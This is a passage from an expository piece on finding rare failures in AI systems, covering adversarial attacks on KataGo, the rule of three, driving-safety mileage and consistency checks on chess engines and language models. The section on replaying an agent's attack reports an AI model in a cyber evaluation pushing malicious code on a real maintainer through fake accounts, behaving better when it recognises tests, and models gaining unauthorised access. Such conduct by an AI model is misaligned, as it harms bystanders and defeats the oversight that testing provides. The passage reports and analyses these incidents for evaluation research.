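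Lan and colleagues looked for single bad moves rather than lost games. They took positions from recorded games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory that already belonged to one player. They counted it as a mistake if a program chose a good move before the change and a losing one after it. They evaluated the positions with KataGo at 800 simulations per move and required its estimated winning chance to stay within 10 percentage points after the stones were added. Because the added stones might also mislead KataGo, they had it examine the move that had been best in the original position as well.

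The researchers tested KataGo, at 50 simulations per move, on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. In 68% of the games they found at least one position where adding stones led KataGo to a losing move, and in 58% they found one where adding stones badly distorted its evaluation. In one example, KataGo was playing Black and could capture a large group of white stones. After the researchers added two stones elsewhere, it saved four of its own stones instead and let the white group live.

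Three amateur players then looked at 100 examples from all the experiments. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the examples, and after discussion they agreed on the rest. When a program had played without search, the amateurs could always see that its new move was wrong. When it had used search, they could see this in only 70% of cases, because the mistakes were subtler.

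Unlike a lost game, this method identifies the bad move, but it relies on KataGo's evaluation and on what amateurs can see for themselves. Fifty simulations may also be too few for KataGo to be superhuman. Wang and colleagues add that the altered positions are unrealistic, because KataGo's network also receives the recent moves, and the added stones make it look as if KataGo had just played a pointless move. Lan and colleagues found that the order of moves matters. When they averaged the network's choices over two orders, attacks with a single added stone succeeded in 58% of games instead of 84%.

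## How cheap repeated trials expose rare failures

The second adversary that Wang and colleagues built beat KataGo in most of its games, but it needed about a million training games to learn how. KataGo had played 56.6 million training games without learning to recognise the danger of rings. Players had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, and the researchers know of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. Finding a failure so rare in ordinary play takes a great many trials, and in games each trial takes very little time and computation.

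### The rule of three

Suppose a program fails in a share p of the situations it meets, and a tester tries it in n independently chosen situations. The chance that every trial goes well is (1 − p)ⁿ. A clean run does not prove that p is zero, but a large p would make a clean run unlikely. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which the chance of a clean run falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

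p ≈ 3/n.

Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n trials without a failure. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember this rule whenever they read of a complication rate of zero, in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). A surgeon who has performed 300 operations without a death can be 95% confident that the death rate is below 1%, but not that it is zero.

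The same calculation gives the number of trials needed to find a failure. If a program fails once in 10,000 situations, a tester needs about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. With 10,000 trials the chance is 63%, and with 1,000 it is under 10%.

The bound is not an estimate of the failure rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that basing later decisions on such cautious figures can backfire, and recommends using all the available information. For example, a hospital might reject a new operation with no deaths in 30 patients because the upper bound on its death rate is 10%, and keep an older one that kills 5% of patients. That is probably the wrong choice if the new operation is a small change to a very safe one.

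The rule also assumes that the trials resemble later use. KataGo probably meets a dangerous ring very rarely when it plays itself, but it could still lose often to an opponent who builds rings on purpose. Searching for failures deliberately often takes fewer trials than waiting for them to occur. Fluri and colleagues tested 50,000 positions with each method, and guided search found up to nine times as many large contradictions in Leela's evaluations as random sampling did. However, a guided search doesn't give a failure rate, because it selects positions that are likely to cause failures.

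### What the game studies spent

Researchers can run large experiments on game programs with modest equipment. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, played 17,400 chess games on a web server's free tier. Other studies used more computing power:

| Study | Program tested | Trials | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haque and colleagues | Leela, four-piece endings | 20.6 million positions | Up to 1,600 simulations per position |
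| Fluri and colleagues | Leela | 400,000 positions from master games, 200,000 generated positions | 73.5 GPU-days |
| Wang and colleagues, first adversary | KataGo | 91,800 training games | 20.4 GPU-days |
| Wang and colleagues, second adversary | KataGo | 1.01 million training games | 2,223 GPU-days |
| Flick and colleagues | Stockfish at reduced strength | 17,400 games | 10 milliseconds per move |

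A GPU-day is one day's work by one graphics processor. Fluri and colleagues used a newer processor, which Wang and colleagues rate at about 1.7 of their standard units, so the 73.5 GPU-days equal about 125 of the standard GPU-days used in the rows below.

The second adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo, but less than 2% as many games. Its later games took a lot of computing because KataGo searched deeply before each move. Retraining the adversary against the version of KataGo that had practised with rings took another 1,155 GPU-days and produced a lower win rate. Wang and colleagues think much more practice of this kind might make exploiting KataGo require an impractical amount of computing. The weakness could still exist even if nobody had enough computing to find it.

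The final tests needed between 50 and about 1,050 games for most settings, far fewer than the training. Someone who knows how to cause a failure can produce it often, even if it is rare in ordinary play.

### Determinism, resets, parallel runs and query access

Fluri and colleagues ran Leela on a single thread and switched off several features that save time by working in parallel or reusing results. These changes made Leela slower but no weaker, and made it give practically the same evaluation of a position every time. When a deterministic program fails, the tester can repeat the failure on demand and rule out chance. But two deterministic programs always play the same game from the same position, so a thousand repeats count as one trial. Testers therefore add some randomness to the play and record the seed, the number from which the computer generates its random choices. The games then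 differ, but anyone can reproduce each one.

With an exact reset, the tester can also change one thing at a time, such as the search budget or a single stone. The reset must restore everything that affects play. Flick and colleagues gave Stockfish only the current position before each move, without the moves that led to it, so the engine could not detect repeated positions. In a follow-up with 1,800 games, 68 were drawn because the same position had occurred five times.

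Independent trials can run in parallel. The 2,223 GPU-days would take one GPU six years, but a hundred GPUs only about three weeks. Splitting up a single search works less well. KataGo tends to play worse when it divides the same number of visits among more threads.

With query access, a tester can give the program any input and read the output. Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position, although they did not use its internal weights, and the copy they attacked did not change while they trained their adversary. KataGo's developers had also published its earlier versions, which helped because an adversary learns little from losing every game. The adversary started against an early, weak version and moved to a later one when it won more than half its games. After it reached the latest version, it played against KataGo with larger and larger search budgets.

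The same adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained on. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, another superhuman program. People have beaten both programs with the same trick, so both have the weakness, but the adversary still chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies rather than theirs. An outside tester who can reach an AI model only through a paid service may face a limit on queries, and the company may replace the model during testing.

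### When cheap games mislead

Flick and colleagues tested whether the best chess opening depends on the players' strength. They had Stockfish play itself at three reduced strengths, and fixed either White's first move or Black's reply to the advance of the king's pawn. They tried ten options for each, with 290 games per option at each strength. White's most successful first move was different at every strength, which suggested that the best opening does depend on strength, but two of the leads in the study were by a single game.

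Even if all ten options were equally good, chance alone would typically separate the highest and lowest win rates by about nine percentage points. The actual gaps were 12 to 14 points for White's moves and 8 to 10 for Black's replies. Statistical tests gave no reliable evidence that the ranking depended on strength, although they could easily have missed a small effect.

The researchers then simulated studies in which they knew the true win rates. They assumed that win rates varied between openings with a standard deviation of three points, near the top of what the real games suggested. The opening that led after 290 games was truly the best in only 44% of the simulations. Raising this to 80% took about 5,000 games per opening.

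The method was also tested on Connect Four to check that it could find a real difference. With perfect play, the first player wins only by starting in the centre column. Two copies of a weak program played 290 games from each column. The first player won 63% of the games that began in the centre and between 32% and 45% of those that began in each other column, so the method clearly identified the right column. Each of the 107 games that the first player failed to win from the centre also contains a provable error. One game is enough to prove an error, but ranking close alternatives can take thousands because it depends on a small difference between averages.

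The chess games gave only weak evidence that White does badly by moving the queen's pawn one square. In the first set of games, that move won 40% of the time, against 47% for the other nine moves. In a fresh set, the gap shrank to between two and three points, small enough to be chance. The researchers had picked the move because it had the worst overall result of the ten, and a move picked that way from noisy results usually looks worse than it is.

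Some results changed when the researchers repeated the experiment on a different computer. At the weakest setting, 1% of games were draws in the original run and 19% on a laptop with the same engine settings. The engine had ten milliseconds for each move, and a faster processor can search more positions in that time. The researchers had also rewritten the program that ran the games, so they could not say which change was responsible. In later experiments they fixed the number of nodes searched per move instead of the time.

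### Hundreds of millions of miles

Trials of self-driving cars are slower, and a failure can kill someone. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated how many miles such cars must drive to show that they are safe. In 2013, road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles, without a death before we could be 95% confident that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

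Injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so they require fewer miles:

| What the miles should show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', if no case occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The cars' rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% below human drivers' | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

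The last row gives the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Safer cars are harder to assess because the failures testers need to count are rarer.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2025) complains that a paper with these calculations ignores similar aerospace work from almost 25 years earlier. In the same exchange, Phil Koopman calls the paper dated and says later work has explored the limits of such calculations.

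Suppose a company's cars have driven 275 million miles and injured 80% fewer people per mile than human drivers do. That is more than enough driving to detect such a large difference in injuries, but not to settle whether the cars also cause fewer deaths. At the 2013 rate for human drivers, about three people would die over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would only just show, with 95% confidence, that the cars have a lower death rate. If the cars drove most of those miles carrying passengers, the company would also have released them before it had the evidence.

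### What a simulator leaves out

Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation as one way to supplement test drives. Simulation has much of the convenience of games, because a developer can run the same junction thousands of times, in parallel and without risk to anyone. But unlike a chess program, which practises on the real game, a driving program in a simulator encounters only what its programmers put there.

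A car's real failure rate is p = a + b, where a is the rate of failures in situations that the simulator reproduces faithfully and b is the rate of all other failures. After n simulated miles without a failure, a is below about 3/n by the rule of three, if the simulated situations are as common as on real roads. But b could still be anything, because only real driving can put a bound on it. If the simulator never includes patrol cars holding back traffic, a billion simulated miles will not reveal how the car behaves when it meets them.

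Failures in a simulator also need checking, because the simulator may have caused them. If the car brakes for a badly rendered shadow, the developer can attribute the failure to the car only after showing that it would receive much the same input on a real street.

### Replaying an AI agent's attack

An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks through actions such as running commands and using websites. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing how well Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 could retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute runs such tests with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what a model can do.

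According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, 13 runs give a 95% chance of seeing such actions at least once. AISI (2026) reports that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused the code, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

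Researchers can give a model the same instructions again, but they cannot reset the maintainer or the internet, so AISI's researchers built simulated copies of the evaluation and ran the model in them. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Telling it that the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the attack rate. These replays make it much less plausible that the model had made an honest mistake about who was real, as one might have concluded from the original transcript alone.

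Good behaviour in a replay is harder to interpret than bad behaviour. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Chess engines do not raise this problem, because a chess position does not show whether it comes from a test or a tournament.

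If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, the rule of three gives too low a bound. Suppose it passes 30,000 tests but recognises 90% of them. Only the other 3,000 are evidence of how it acts in real use, so the upper bound on its failure rate there is 1 in 1,000, not 1 in 10,000. In practice nobody knows what percentage a model recognises, but testers can try to lower it by making tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used test runs that models could not reliably distinguish from real deployment, but still listed awareness of evaluation as a limitation.

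The most realistic tests run on live systems, where a failure can harm people during the trial. Anthropic notes that open internet access was standard in AISI's cyber tests at the time and no longer is. Removing that access protects bystanders, but it may also make a test easier to recognise.

Testers have also run live trials by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

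Failures are also easier to find in games such as chess, where the result shows at once who lost, than in an agent's work, where misconduct may be hidden in a long transcript. Anthropic found three of these four cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and the fourth in a set that this search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four cases and no others as severe.

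A scan with sensitivity s detects a failure in only a share p · s of trials, where p is the true failure rate, so if n trials turn up nothing, the upper bound on p is about 3/(s · n). A scan that catches one failure in ten needs ten times as many trials as a perfect one to reach the same bound. Anthropic's scan caught all four known cases, but these were not a random sample, because earlier searches had already found them. Even if they had been random, the 95% lower bound on the scan's sensitivity would be only 47%, since s⁴ = 0.05 when s is about 0.47.

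### Decisions that happen once

A company can merge with a particular rival only once, and two governments can't sign the same treaty 30,000 times from the same starting point. After a single successful trial, 3/n is a poor approximation, but the exact equation, 1 − p = 0.05, gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 95% on the failure rate p.

Counting other mergers increases the number of trials. If an AI adviser had recommended 30 mergers and none had failed, the rule would give a failure rate below about 10%. But the rule applies only if the mergers are independent and similar to the next one. Several may have succeeded because of the same economic boom, and the next merger may come after the boom ends.

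A bank could submit the documents for one merger to the AI adviser a thousand times, with small changes to the figures, and count how often the recommendation changes. If the adviser recommends the merger 990 times, its advice is stable, but the bank still does not know whether it is right, because the runs do not test what happens after the companies merge.

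## Contradictions as proof of error without the right answer

Suppose the bank's adviser recommends the merger when the target company's accounts come first in the file, but advises against it when they come last. The order of the documents does not affect whether the merger is a good idea, so one of the two recommendations must be wrong. The bank can know this without consulting a better adviser or waiting to see how the merger turns out.

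### If P, then Q

Fluri and colleagues give this argument a general form. Let x₁, …, xₙ be inputs and y₁, …, yₙ the correct answers to them, which nobody needs to know. A consistency rule pairs a relation P between inputs with a relation Q between answers, so that

P(x₁, …, xₙ) implies Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

Suppose that whenever questions x₁, …, xₙ satisfy a condition P, their correct answers must satisfy a condition Q. To test a system f, the tester looks for questions that satisfy P but whose answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ) violate Q. At least one of those answers must be wrong, although the violation does not show which. The tester must be able to verify P and Q, but does not need to know the correct answer to any of the questions.

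The size of a contradiction also sets a minimum size for the error. Suppose two positions have the same value v, and an engine scores them s₁ and s₂. Then

|s₁ − v| + |s₂ − v| ≥ |s₁ − s₂|,

so at least one score is off by half the difference or more. Leela scores positions on the same scale as the game value, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. If two scores for equivalent positions differ by more than 1, at least one of them is more than 0.5 from the true value, and therefore closer to a wrong result than to the right one. A smaller difference proves less. Scores of 0.1 and 0.4 for the same drawn position contradict each other as estimates, but both are closer to a draw than to a win.

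### Four checks for chess engines

Fluri and colleagues tested chess engines with four rules:

| Check | Positions compared | What should hold |
|---|---|---|
| Forced move | A position with only one legal move, and the position after it | Same value |
| Board transformation | A position without pawns or castling rights, and the same position rotated or reflected | Same value |
| Colour swap | Any position, and a copy in which White and Black trade places | Same value for the player to move |
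| Recommended move | A position, and the position after the engine's own choice | Nearly the same value |

Leela scores a position for the player to move, so after a move the score should change sign but keep its size. A position can be rotated into an equivalent one only if it has no pawns, because pawns move in one direction, and no castling, which depends on where the king and rooks started. Such a position has eight equivalent versions, counting the original: four rotations, each with or without a reflection.

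The first three rules follow from the rules of chess. The recommended-move check is less strict, because the true value stays the same only if the recommended move is sound. If the score drops sharply after the move, either the move was an error or at least one of the scores was wrong. Small changes are normal because the result becomes more certain as the game goes on, and the researchers did not count them as failures.

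### What the checks found in Leela

The 400,000 real positions were middlegames from master games, with at least ten pieces on the board. The 200,000 synthetic positions had eight pieces, the same four for each side. Leela searched 400 nodes per position. The table gives the share of positions in which two scores that should match differed by more than a given amount:

| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
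|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 200,000 synthetic | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 real | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced move | 400,000 real | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Colour swap | 400,000 real | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large contradictions were rare, but the 0.03% in the second row is still about 120 positions. In one, from a master game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and put Black's winning chance at 68%. After the move, which lets White force mate, Leela's estimate fell to 0%. The first row overstates how often Leela fails on any single rotation or reflection, because it records the largest difference across seven transformations of each board.

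The low rates for the colour swap probably reflect Leela's design. AlphaZero-type networks receive the board from the point of view of the player to move, so swapping the colours hardly changes the input. Leela would pass most of these tests even if its evaluations were poor.

More search made Leela more consistent, but only gradually. In the recommended-move check, differences above 0.25 fell from 11.2% of positions with one node of search to 0.2% with 400 nodes and 0.03% with 3,200. Increasing the search eightfold, from 400 to 3,200 nodes, reduced failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6, depending on the threshold. For differences above 0.05, each doubling of the search removed about 30% of the failures on average.

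The researchers also used a genetic algorithm to look for contradictions. It started with 1,000 random positions and kept those whose scores changed most when the board was turned by 180 degrees. It then swapped pieces between them, made small random changes and repeated the process for up to 20 generations. Against Leela with 1,600 nodes, this guided search found fewer small contradictions than random sampling did, but more large ones:

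| Method | Over 0.05 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 15.0% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Guided search, three runs | 8.5–8.9% | 0.9–1.2% | 0.2–0.5% | 0.08–0.2% |

One of the three runs also found a difference above 1, which random sampling never did.

### The dispute over Stockfish

Méndez and colleagues applied similar checks to Stockfish 15 on more than 40,000 positions and found violations of every rule. They concluded that their method could identify issues in what was widely considered the best engine. But Martin and colleagues repeated the study and concluded that such tests are not yet an effective way to find faults in Stockfish.

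Both teams counted a violation only if two scores x and y differed by more than a set number of centipawns and the ratio |x − y| / (|x| + |y|) exceeded a set limit. The ratio gives less weight to a difference between 1,000 and 1,100 centipawns than to one between 50 and 150. Méndez and colleagues had Stockfish search only 10 plies. When Martin and colleagues ran the colour-swap check under the same conditions, 31% of pairs failed with the strictest limits (10 centipawns and a ratio of 0.05) and 10% with the loosest (100 centipawns and 0.5).

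One of the rules can flag correct evaluations as errors. It assumes that replacing one of a player's pieces with a stronger one never makes that player's position worse. Suppose it is Black's turn, Black has only a king on a8, and White has a king on h1 and a rook on c7. Black must move the king to b8, the rook moves away, and White wins. With a queen on c7 instead of the rook, Black has no legal move and is not in check, so the game is drawn by stalemate. An engine that scored the second position lower for White would be right, but would violate the rule. This hardly affects the dispute, because the rule produced very few violations.

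Martin and colleagues expected the contradictions to fade with deeper search. They did fade on positions from real games, but not on the original positions, many of which were random or came from puzzles. On the original positions, the colour-swap check failed about seven percentage points more often at depths of 15 and 20 than at depth 10. In 21,000 positions from Lichess games, searched to depth 20, reflecting the board almost never changed the score by more than 30 centipawns.

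The researchers also gave Stockfish up to 15 minutes on each of 200 realistic positions, and in every case they found a depth beyond which the contradictions stopped. But the scores can agree at several depths in a row and then disagree again. In a position from one of Magnus Carlsen's games, Stockfish's scores for the original and the colour-swapped copy agreed at every depth from 12 to 19. At depth 20, Stockfish gave White an advantage of 0.66 pawns in the original. In the copy, where Black has White's original position, it gave Black an advantage of 2.17 pawns. The scores disagreed again at depths 22 and 24, and then agreed from 25 to 30.

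To find the cause, Martin and colleagues examined Stockfish's code. Stockfish lists legal moves in an order that depends on their squares, so reflecting the board changes the order. Its shortcuts, such as searching moves later in the list less deeply, then apply to different moves, so it explores different lines. The researchers modified Stockfish to list both positions' moves in matching order. At depth 10, this eliminated 95% of the differences in random positions and 64% of those in Lichess positions. At depth 20, it eliminated only 10% and 5%, although it reduced about half of the differences to less than 0.4.

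They call this behaviour "a feature, not a bug", because forcing a matching order would slow Stockfish down without making it play better. That is a good reason for the developers to leave the code alone, but it does not make both scores right. At depth 20, Stockfish found a forced mate in one position but not in its equivalent in more than 3% of the random pairs and 0.4% of the Lichess pairs. Reflecting every move of a forced mate gives a forced mate in the equivalent position, so Stockfish missed a mate in each of these pairs. The two teams largely disagree about what counts as a fault. Méndez and colleagues show that Stockfish's scores contradict each other, and Martin and colleagues show that the contradictions are not due to a programming mistake and seldom matter at the depths players use.

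Contradictions fade as the search deepens, but that does not show that the final scores are correct either. Stockfish scored the fortress at +7 after a very long search, and with the colours swapped it would probably give about +7 to the other side, so the two scores would agree even though both were wrong.

Fluri and colleagues' own tests of Stockfish suggest that consistency is a poor guide to strength. They compared its neural network with its older evaluation function, which programmers wrote by hand. With 81,000 nodes, the network version was about as strong as Leela in the main tests. The handwritten version needed 4.1 million nodes to reach the same strength. The table shows how often scores differed by more than 0.25:

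| Stockfish version | Nodes | Colour swap | Board transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 81,000 | 4.7% | 3.6% |
| Handwritten | 4.1 million | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Handwritten | 81,000 | 4.5% | 12.4% |

The first two versions are equally strong, but the network version failed the colour-swap check more than three times as often. The first and third failed it about equally often, even though the first would win a large majority of their games. These percentages are not comparable with Leela's, because Stockfish reports a win as certain once its advantage is large enough, which inflates the differences.

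### When the score is wrong but the move is right

An engine might score a won position at +2 and its mirror image at +6, yet play a winning move in both. Its scores are then unreliable, but it has made no provable error.

An engine may choose a different move when a position is reflected, but both choices may be correct because many positions have several sound moves. The difference would prove an error only if the tester knew that the position had just one sound move, which requires a tablebase or another outside source.

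The recommended-move check comes closest to testing a move. When Leela's estimate fell from 68% to 0%, the later search found a danger that the earlier one missed. The drop gives the tester a position to examine, but it does not prove that the rook move was an error, because Black's position may already have been lost.

Wrong scores also matter to people who rely on them. In the Carlsen position, an analyst running the engine at depth 20 would see an advantage 151 centipawns larger or smaller depending on which version of the board they entered. One player Martin and colleagues interviewed said an edge of 0.3 pawns can be significant in a quiet position. And if an AI system's task is to estimate the chance that a merger will fail, it chooses no move, so a wrong estimate means it has failed at the task.

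### Language models and rotated boards

Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran similar checks on six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each type of change, they asked each model to score 500 pairs of positions in centipawns. Stockfish evaluates positions far more accurately than these models, so the researchers could also check the scores against it.

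When the researchers rotated pawnless boards by 180 degrees, even the best of the six models gave consistent scores for only 10.6% of pairs. Two scores counted as consistent if they were within 300 centipawns of each other, roughly the value of a knight or bishop. On boards reflected from left to right, GPT-5.1 was consistent on 73.2% of pairs and DeepSeek Chat on 76.0%. When the researchers described the same position in words instead of FEN notation, the models were consistent on between 54.2% and 97.4% of pairs.

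In 223 of the 500 rotated pairs, the original position allowed castling and the rotated one did not, so the two were not exactly equivalent. The researchers kept only pairs that Stockfish scored within 80 centipawns of each other, so the test relies on an engine's judgement for these 223 pairs. But the other 277 pairs were exactly equivalent, and no model was consistent on more than 53 of the 500 pairs, so each model failed on at least 224 of the exactly equivalent ones.

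Many of the failures came from misreading the position. The models declined to score a rotated position 1,367 times, and in 1,324 of these cases they called a legal position illegal. In 818 cases they said one side had more than one king, which anyone can disprove by looking at the board. In 444 of the 500 rotated positions, White's king was on the seventh or eighth rank, where it seldom stands in ordinary games. Five of the six models answered without a separate reasoning phase and might have done better with one.

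The average size of the contradictions gives a misleading ranking of the models. On rotated boards, GPT-5.1's scores differed by 2,531 centipawns on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 627. But Claude's average covers only 48 pairs, compared with 366 for GPT-5.1, because the researchers excluded pairs with a missing score or a score high enough to mean a forced mate. Claude gave at least one mate score in 274 pairs. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the share of consistent pairs alongside the average.

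Leaving rotation aside, the models' ranking by consistency was the same as their ranking by accuracy, except that the top two changed places. This suggests that consistency can indicate accuracy, but the evidence is limited. There were only six models, and one of the four measures of consistency used Stockfish's scores, so some of the agreement was built in. In the reflection test alone, the most consistent model was not the most accurate:

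| Model | Average gap between reflected pairs | Average distance from Stockfish's score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 95 | 396 |
| GPT-5.1 | 181 | 359 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 196 | 337 |

All figures are in centipawns. Kimi also left 109 of the 500 pairs unanswered, which may have removed some of its worst contradictions.

### How a wrong evaluator can pass

A programmer can make any evaluator pass every symmetry check. Take a position x without pawns or castling rights, and let g₁x, …, g₈x be its eight equivalent versions. Replace the evaluator f with the average

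A(x) = [f(g₁x) + … + f(g₈x)] / 8.

If a tester rotates or reflects x, the average covers the same eight boards in a different order, so the score stays the same however bad f is.

All eight versions have the same true value v, so the average squared error of f over them splits into two parts:

average of (f(gᵢx) − v)² = (A(x) − v)² + average of (f(gᵢx) − A(x))².

The last term measures how much the eight scores disagree with each other, which is all that a symmetry check can detect. The term before it is the error they share, which averaging does not change.

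Suppose the position is a draw, with a true value of 0, and the evaluator gives the eight versions scores of 0.5, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9. The average is 0.7, so the shared error contributes 0.49 to the average squared error, and the disagreement contributes 0.015. A symmetry check on the original evaluator would find a difference of up to 0.4. After averaging, it would find none, but the squared error has fallen by only 3% and the evaluator still scores the draw as a likely win.

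A program can make the same mistake in every orientation of the board. A ring of stones in Go is still a ring after a rotation or reflection, so if KataGo overrates the ring's safety in all eight orientations, averaging the eight scores will not correct the mistake.

An evaluator that gives every position a score of 0 passes all four of Fluri and colleagues' checks. It is even right about every drawn position. (Any other constant fails the forced-move check, because the score should change sign after a move.)

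The forced-move and recommended-move checks can reveal more than the symmetry checks because they compare positions that are not equivalent copies. Extending these checks to every position and every legal move would prove an evaluator correct, provided that finished games have the right scores and the rules guarantee that every game ends. A complete check of a tablebase's entries proves it correct in a similar way.

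But an evaluator can pass a consistency test and still be wrong if the test omits some situations. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows this for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The *Bellman equation* says that the value of a situation equals the next reward plus γ times the value of the next situation, where γ is a discount factor slightly below 1. Only the true values satisfy this equation everywhere. If the data omit a situation that affects the others, infinitely many wrong evaluators can satisfy the equation exactly in all the remaining situations.

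Their simplest example has two situations and no rewards, so both true values are 0. The data contain only the step from the first situation to the second. An evaluator that values the first at C and the second at C/γ satisfies the equation for that step, because γ · C/γ = C. C can be any number, so an evaluator can satisfy the equation however large its error is.

Errors in the same direction also cancel. If an evaluator is off by Δ before a step and by Δ′ after it, the check detects only Δ − γΔ′. With γ = 0.99, an evaluator that is too high by 1 everywhere has a mismatch of only 0.01. If its errors are the same size but randomly too high or too low, the average mismatch is about 1. In Fujimoto and colleagues' experiments, training an evaluator to minimise the mismatch directly produced smaller mismatches but larger errors than another standard method.

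In chess, errors cancel when they favour the same player before and after a move. In the fortress game, Stockfish's estimate stayed about as high after each move as before, so it would have passed the recommended-move check almost every time.

### Settling a contradiction and measuring sensitivity

In chess, a tester can often find out which of two contradictory scores is wrong. A longer search may find a forced mate, which also settles the value of the equivalent position, and in an ending with seven pieces or fewer a tablebase gives the answer immediately. Fluri and colleagues also applied their scheme to forecasts and legal decisions, where a tester has no comparably quick way to settle a contradiction.

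A tester could also use tablebases to measure a check's sensitivity. Anderson and colleagues used them to label errors in a large collection of human moves. The tester would label an engine's moves in the same way, run the consistency check on each position where the engine erred, and count how often the check finds a contradiction. Leela made 46 mistakes in the ending of queen against rook with 400 simulations per move, so testing the other seven versions of each position would take only 322 more searches.

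No study appears to have tested consistency checks on positions that tablebases have solved. Fluri and colleagues chose real positions with at least ten pieces, partly because endings are already well studied. Their synthetic positions had eight pieces, one more than the complete tablebases cover. Martin and colleagues also left out endings with seven pieces when they searched for the depth at which contradictions stop. In work related to that of Liaqat, Sindhu and Siddiqui (2020), researchers planted faults in a chess program and tested whether consistency rules would catch them. But according to Martin and colleagues, those rules were meant to detect illegal moves, so the results do not show how well a check catches bad evaluations.

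Outside games, *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) describes a fault that four robustness checks missed in a machine-written dataset. When the researchers planted the same kind of fault in a dataset built with a way to tell whether each item was correct, an automatic check caught it. They do not claim this one case shows how often such faults go unnoticed.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, provide figures from which one can estimate sensitivity. They ran 561,267 tests on three language models, using 36 consistency rules and questions with known answers. A typical test paraphrased a text and checked whether the model's answer stayed the same. The results fell into four groups:

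| | Check passed | Check found a contradiction |
|---|---|---|
| Original answer right | 53% | 11% |
| Original answer wrong | 27% | 10% |

The model's original answer was wrong in about 37% of the tests. The check found a contradiction in about 27% of those cases (its sensitivity), or 10% of all tests. Cho and colleagues explain that when a model gets the original question wrong, it often gives a similar wrong answer to the altered version.

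The true sensitivity is probably lower, because some of the contradictions were false alarms. The researchers reviewed more than 900 of them by hand and found that only about 60% were real faults. In some of the others, the paraphrase had changed the meaning of the text. The check also found a contradiction in about 17% of the tests where the original answer was right. Some of these were false alarms too, but in others the model had answered the altered question wrongly.

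The same calculation for each model gives a sensitivity of about 28% for Hermes 2, 22% for Llama 3.1 and 19% for GPT-4. GPT-4 had the fewest wrong answers, but the check missed a larger share of them than it did for the other two models.

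## Proof checkers and tests in mathematics, code and cryptography

A consistency check can show that several answers contradict each other, but not which one is wrong. In mathematics, a computer can often check a single answer, because mathematicians have fixed rules for what counts as a proof. Programmers and cryptographers have similar but less complete tools.

### How Lean checks a proof

A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs in a formal language. In Lean, a widely used one, every expression has a type. The type of 6 is "natural number", and the type of a proof is the statement it proves. Suppose someone has proved that the square of any even number is even. Lean stores this proof as a function h, which takes a number n and a proof that n is even, and returns a proof that n² is even. If p is a proof that 6 is even, "h 6 p" is a proof that 6² is even. If p only proved that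 6 is positive, the types would not match and Lean would reject the expression.

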